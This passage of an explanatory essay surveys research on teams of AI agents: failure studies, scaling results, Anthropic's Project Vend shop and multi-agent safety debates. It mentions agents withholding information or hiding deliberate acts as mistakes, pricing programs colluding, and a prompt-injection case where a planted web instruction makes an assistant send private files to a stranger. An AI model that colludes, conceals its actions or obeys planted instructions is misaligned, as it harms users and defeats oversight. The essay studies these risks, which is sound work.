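Hadfield and Koh consider whether designers could train workers not to shirk, so that monitoring their effort would be unnecessary. They add that designers can't be sure what a trained model is trying to achieve, so the training may prevent shirking but not other faults.

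Contracts between AI agents can partly work as they do between people. In a 2022 study that Hadfield and Koh cite, learning programs cooperated better when they could write formal contracts with one another. Human colleagues also rely on informal understandings, which work best when one side can compensate the other. But an agent trained to maximise the number of customers it serves has nothing to offer as compensation. Records of past behaviour might help instead, provided the agents can't falsify them. Each record would also have to cover every copy of a model, because otherwise a developer could delete a copy with a bad record and start a new one.

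Two programs that can read each other's code can each cooperate on condition that the other will, which can make cooperation stable even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. People like Ana and Bea can't prove their intentions this way, and large neural networks may be too hard to read for the method to work.

Remedies that depend on organisation rather than pay seem to carry over best. One is to put checkers in the right order. Suppose a report has a 50% chance of being wrong, and agents A and B will each revise it. A corrects 80% of wrong reports but spoils 20% of right ones, while B corrects 60% and spoils 10%. The final report is wrong 16% of the time if B goes last and 20% of the time if A does, even though A catches more errors. Hadfield and Koh describe a 2025 result that the agent with the highest ratio of correcting to spoiling should always go last.

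### What goes wrong in practice

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,642 records of teams at work, taken from seven systems. Human experts read about 150 records and listed 14 kinds of failure. A language model then applied the list more widely, and its labels agreed well with the experts' on a sample.

About 44% of the failures came from the design of the system. For example, agents repeated steps they had already finished or didn't recognise that the task was over. Another 24% came from poor checking. The remaining 32% were classed as "inter-agent misalignment", though most of these weren't conflicts of goals. The most common type, at 13.2% of all failures, was an agent acting differently from its own stated reasoning. Agents ignored another agent's input in 1.9% of cases and withheld useful information in only 0.85%.

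An agent may withhold information from a teammate without doing so deliberately, even when both have the same goal. In one record, a supervising agent told a worker to log in to a phone app with an email address. The worker had just read that the app required a phone number, but it tried the email address anyway and then reported only that the login details were wrong.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes agents that fail "incompetently", because they are unreliable, from agents that fail "competently", by pursuing their own goals in ways that harm the group. Nearly all the failures on Cemri and colleagues' list are of the incompetent kind. The list is good evidence of what was holding these teams back, but weaker evidence that agents' goals never conflict. The developers had given all the agents a common task, such as writing a program,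 and most of the agents ran on models from around 2024. An agent that hid something on purpose might also leave a record that looks like a mistake.

Better organisation helped even when the agents stayed the same. Cemri and colleagues modified ChatDev, a team of agents that imitates a software company. Clearer roles raised its success rate by 9.4 percentage points. Separately, adding a check of whether the program met its overall purpose raised the rate by 15.6 points. ChatDev's original checker had approved a chess program that allowed illegal moves, because it checked things like whether the code would compile but not whether the program followed the rules of chess. Many tasks still failed after both changes.

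Discussion among agents can also do harm. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents forecasting the outcomes of prediction markets. In one case, the agents' criticism of one another suppressed a correct minority view. In another, agents worked in a chain, and the later ones produced a confident forecast without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. These are individual cases, so they don't show how common such failures are. But agents that persuade one another lose the independence that makes a jury's majority reliable.

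### When adding agents helps

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with small teams in 260 combinations of model, team structure and test. They gave both the same tools and instructions and matched the total computation each could use, so the members of a team had to share what a single agent had to itself. The table shows the average share of tasks completed on five of the six tests.

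| | One agent | Team with an orchestrator | Team that debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Financial analysis** | 35% | 63% | 61% |
| **Web research** | 32% | 32% | 35% |
| **Office tasks** | 63% | 62% | 66% |
| **Software repairs** | 52% | 51% | 49% |
| **Crafting in Minecraft** | 57% | 28% | 33% |

Across all six tests and every kind of team, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, with an average change of −0.3%.

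Financial analysis suits a team because one agent can read official filings while another follows the news. But crafting an object in the video game Minecraft is a short sequence in which each step depends on the one before. A single agent looked up the recipe for a stone wall, laid out six blocks and crafted it. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. The first two jobs were unnecessary, and the messages about them used up part of the budget.

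Communication generally adds many turns. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, while a team with an orchestrator took 27.7. The orchestrator partly made up for this, since agents under one were less likely to forget a fact they had already established. Workers who never communicated lacked this help and completed 37% of tasks overall, compared with 47% for a single agent.

Kim and colleagues also report that workers that have no contact with each other amplify errors 17.2 times. This figure estimates the extra work caused by coordination failures. Teams fail at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the rate of single agents.

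They also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The rule correctly predicted about 15 of 16 results on two of the tests. But office tasks are an exception, and the effect is no longer clear in a stricter analysis that treats results from the same test as related. Six tests are also too few to separate the effect of how hard a task is for one agent from the effect of how easily a team can divide it.

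*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) looks for the best team size for AI agents building applications. *The Mythical Man-Month* is a classic book on why adding programmers to a late project makes it later, and the study finds a milder version of this effect among AI agents. Each agent processes the least text in teams of about eight, but the total for the whole team keeps rising as the team grows.

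### A shop with a chief executive

In Project Vend, Anthropic had an agent called Claudius run a small shop in its offices. Claudius lost money at first, partly because it gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, it gave Claudius a newer model and better tools. It also added a second agent, called Seymour Cash, to manage Claudius by setting sales targets and deciding on requests for special treatment.

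Discounts then fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Seymour Cash, the chief executive, approved about eight times as many requests for leniency as it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, which cost the shop more per sale than discounts would have. The shop began to make money, but Anthropic thought this might have been despite Seymour Cash. Making Claudius follow a procedure, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price, seems to have helped more.

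Anthropic suspects that Claudius and its boss both treated customers as a friend would because they had learned in training to be helpful. That habit conflicted with the shop's need for a profit, but the two agents weren't in conflict with each other. An owner who hires a lenient human shopkeeper can look for a stricter manager, but a supervisor built from the same model as the shopkeeper is likely to be lenient too. This is only one shop, and Anthropic changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the figures exactly what the boss contributed.

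### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The proof shows that the equations for fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science's "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, their combined running time was about 100 years.

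Kim and colleagues found that when more than three or four agents share a fixed budget, each has too little left for reasoning. This limit need not apply to a company that pays for every extra agent, but money alone doesn't explain why so many agents kept working towards one result.

The most likely explanation is the task itself. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, so a careless agent, or one that wanted to please its supervisor, could not get a false proof accepted. Unlike a count of Rafael's sales, this check leaves out very little of value, although someone still has to make sure that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Agents can also try many approaches at once, and a failed attempt wastes computing time without spoiling the others. The checker made most differences between the agents' goals harmless without having to give them a common goal.

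A fair test of this explanation would be to give the same agents an equally hard problem with no checker. People may also have given the agents some direction. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, but OpenAI denies having seen that work.

Anthropic reported another large search that month, in which about 950 agents spent 21 hours looking through DNA databases and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. No program could confirm the discovery's value, and the system's function was still unknown in early October.

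### Can safe agents make an unsafe team?

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Lewis Hammond and colleagues distinguish three ways groups of agents can go wrong. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, like the two that could not log in to the phone app. Agents with different goals may come into conflict. Agents may also *collude*, which means they cooperate when people would prefer that they didn't.

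Pricing programs can collude even when each one does what its owner wants. Hadfield and Koh review experiments in which independent programs, each setting prices for its own seller, learned to keep prices above the competitive level. They also cite evidence of the same thing at German petrol stations. Testing one program alone might not reveal a problem, because the harm to customers appears only when several programs interact.

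In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that collective harms of this kind may be impossible to predict from what developers know about each agent. They also worry that a network of specialised agents could acquire general abilities that no member has, and that nobody would notice right away. They suggest watching for tasks that groups of agents routinely complete and single agents can't. To limit the damage, they propose that agents trade inside closed markets and that people approve actions that affect the outside world. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that accidents can happen even when every component works as designed, and concludes that testing the components can't replace testing the whole.

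Tomašev and colleagues point out that agents in a team are less likely to have conflicting goals if they are all copies of one model. Hadfield and Koh warn that copies are also more likely to make the same mistakes.

The first results from teams that mix different models are discouraging. In a small trial by Kim and colleagues, mixed teams with an orchestrator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up entirely of a strong model. Mixed teams that debated scored 2 points higher, largely because of their stronger members. Many of the mixtures included weaker models, so the trial doesn't show whether equally good models that make different mistakes would do better together.

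Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues take nearly the opposite view in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*. They argue that a system of limited agents is easier to govern than one powerful model. Developers can test each agent against a narrow job description and give it only the data and tools it needs. Inspectors can read the messages between agents, but they can hardly interpret the calculations inside a large model. People also have centuries of experience governing groups through votes, markets and audits.

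One example from Hyland and colleagues is an office assistant that can read private files, open untrusted web pages and send messages. Someone could plant an instruction on a web page for the assistant to send the files to a stranger. Hyland and colleagues would not let any single agent have all three powers.

Dividing the powers isn't enough, however. If the agent that opens web pages can pass any text to the agent that reads files, and that agent can pass any text to the one that sends messages, the planted instruction can still reach all three. Together, the agents have all the powers that the designers avoided giving to any one of them. Hyland and colleagues therefore want strict limits on what agents may pass to one another as well as on what each may do.

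They accept several other objections. Interactions between limited agents can be harder to predict than the behaviour of one model, and some research is hard to divide into narrow jobs. An orchestrator that has all the information and controls every agent would bring back the single powerful system they hoped to avoid. They suggest giving orchestrators narrow duties too, or using several that check one another.

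Despite their contrasting titles, both sides want someone to monitor the whole team. They disagree mainly about how much protection comes from limiting the individual agents. That depends on whether designers can restrict what agents send each other, and the studies of failed teams suggest that such restrictions would also block useful information. If Priya's first worker may send back only figures from a fixed list, it can't pass on a planted instruction, but it also can't warn her about the lawsuit in the footnote.
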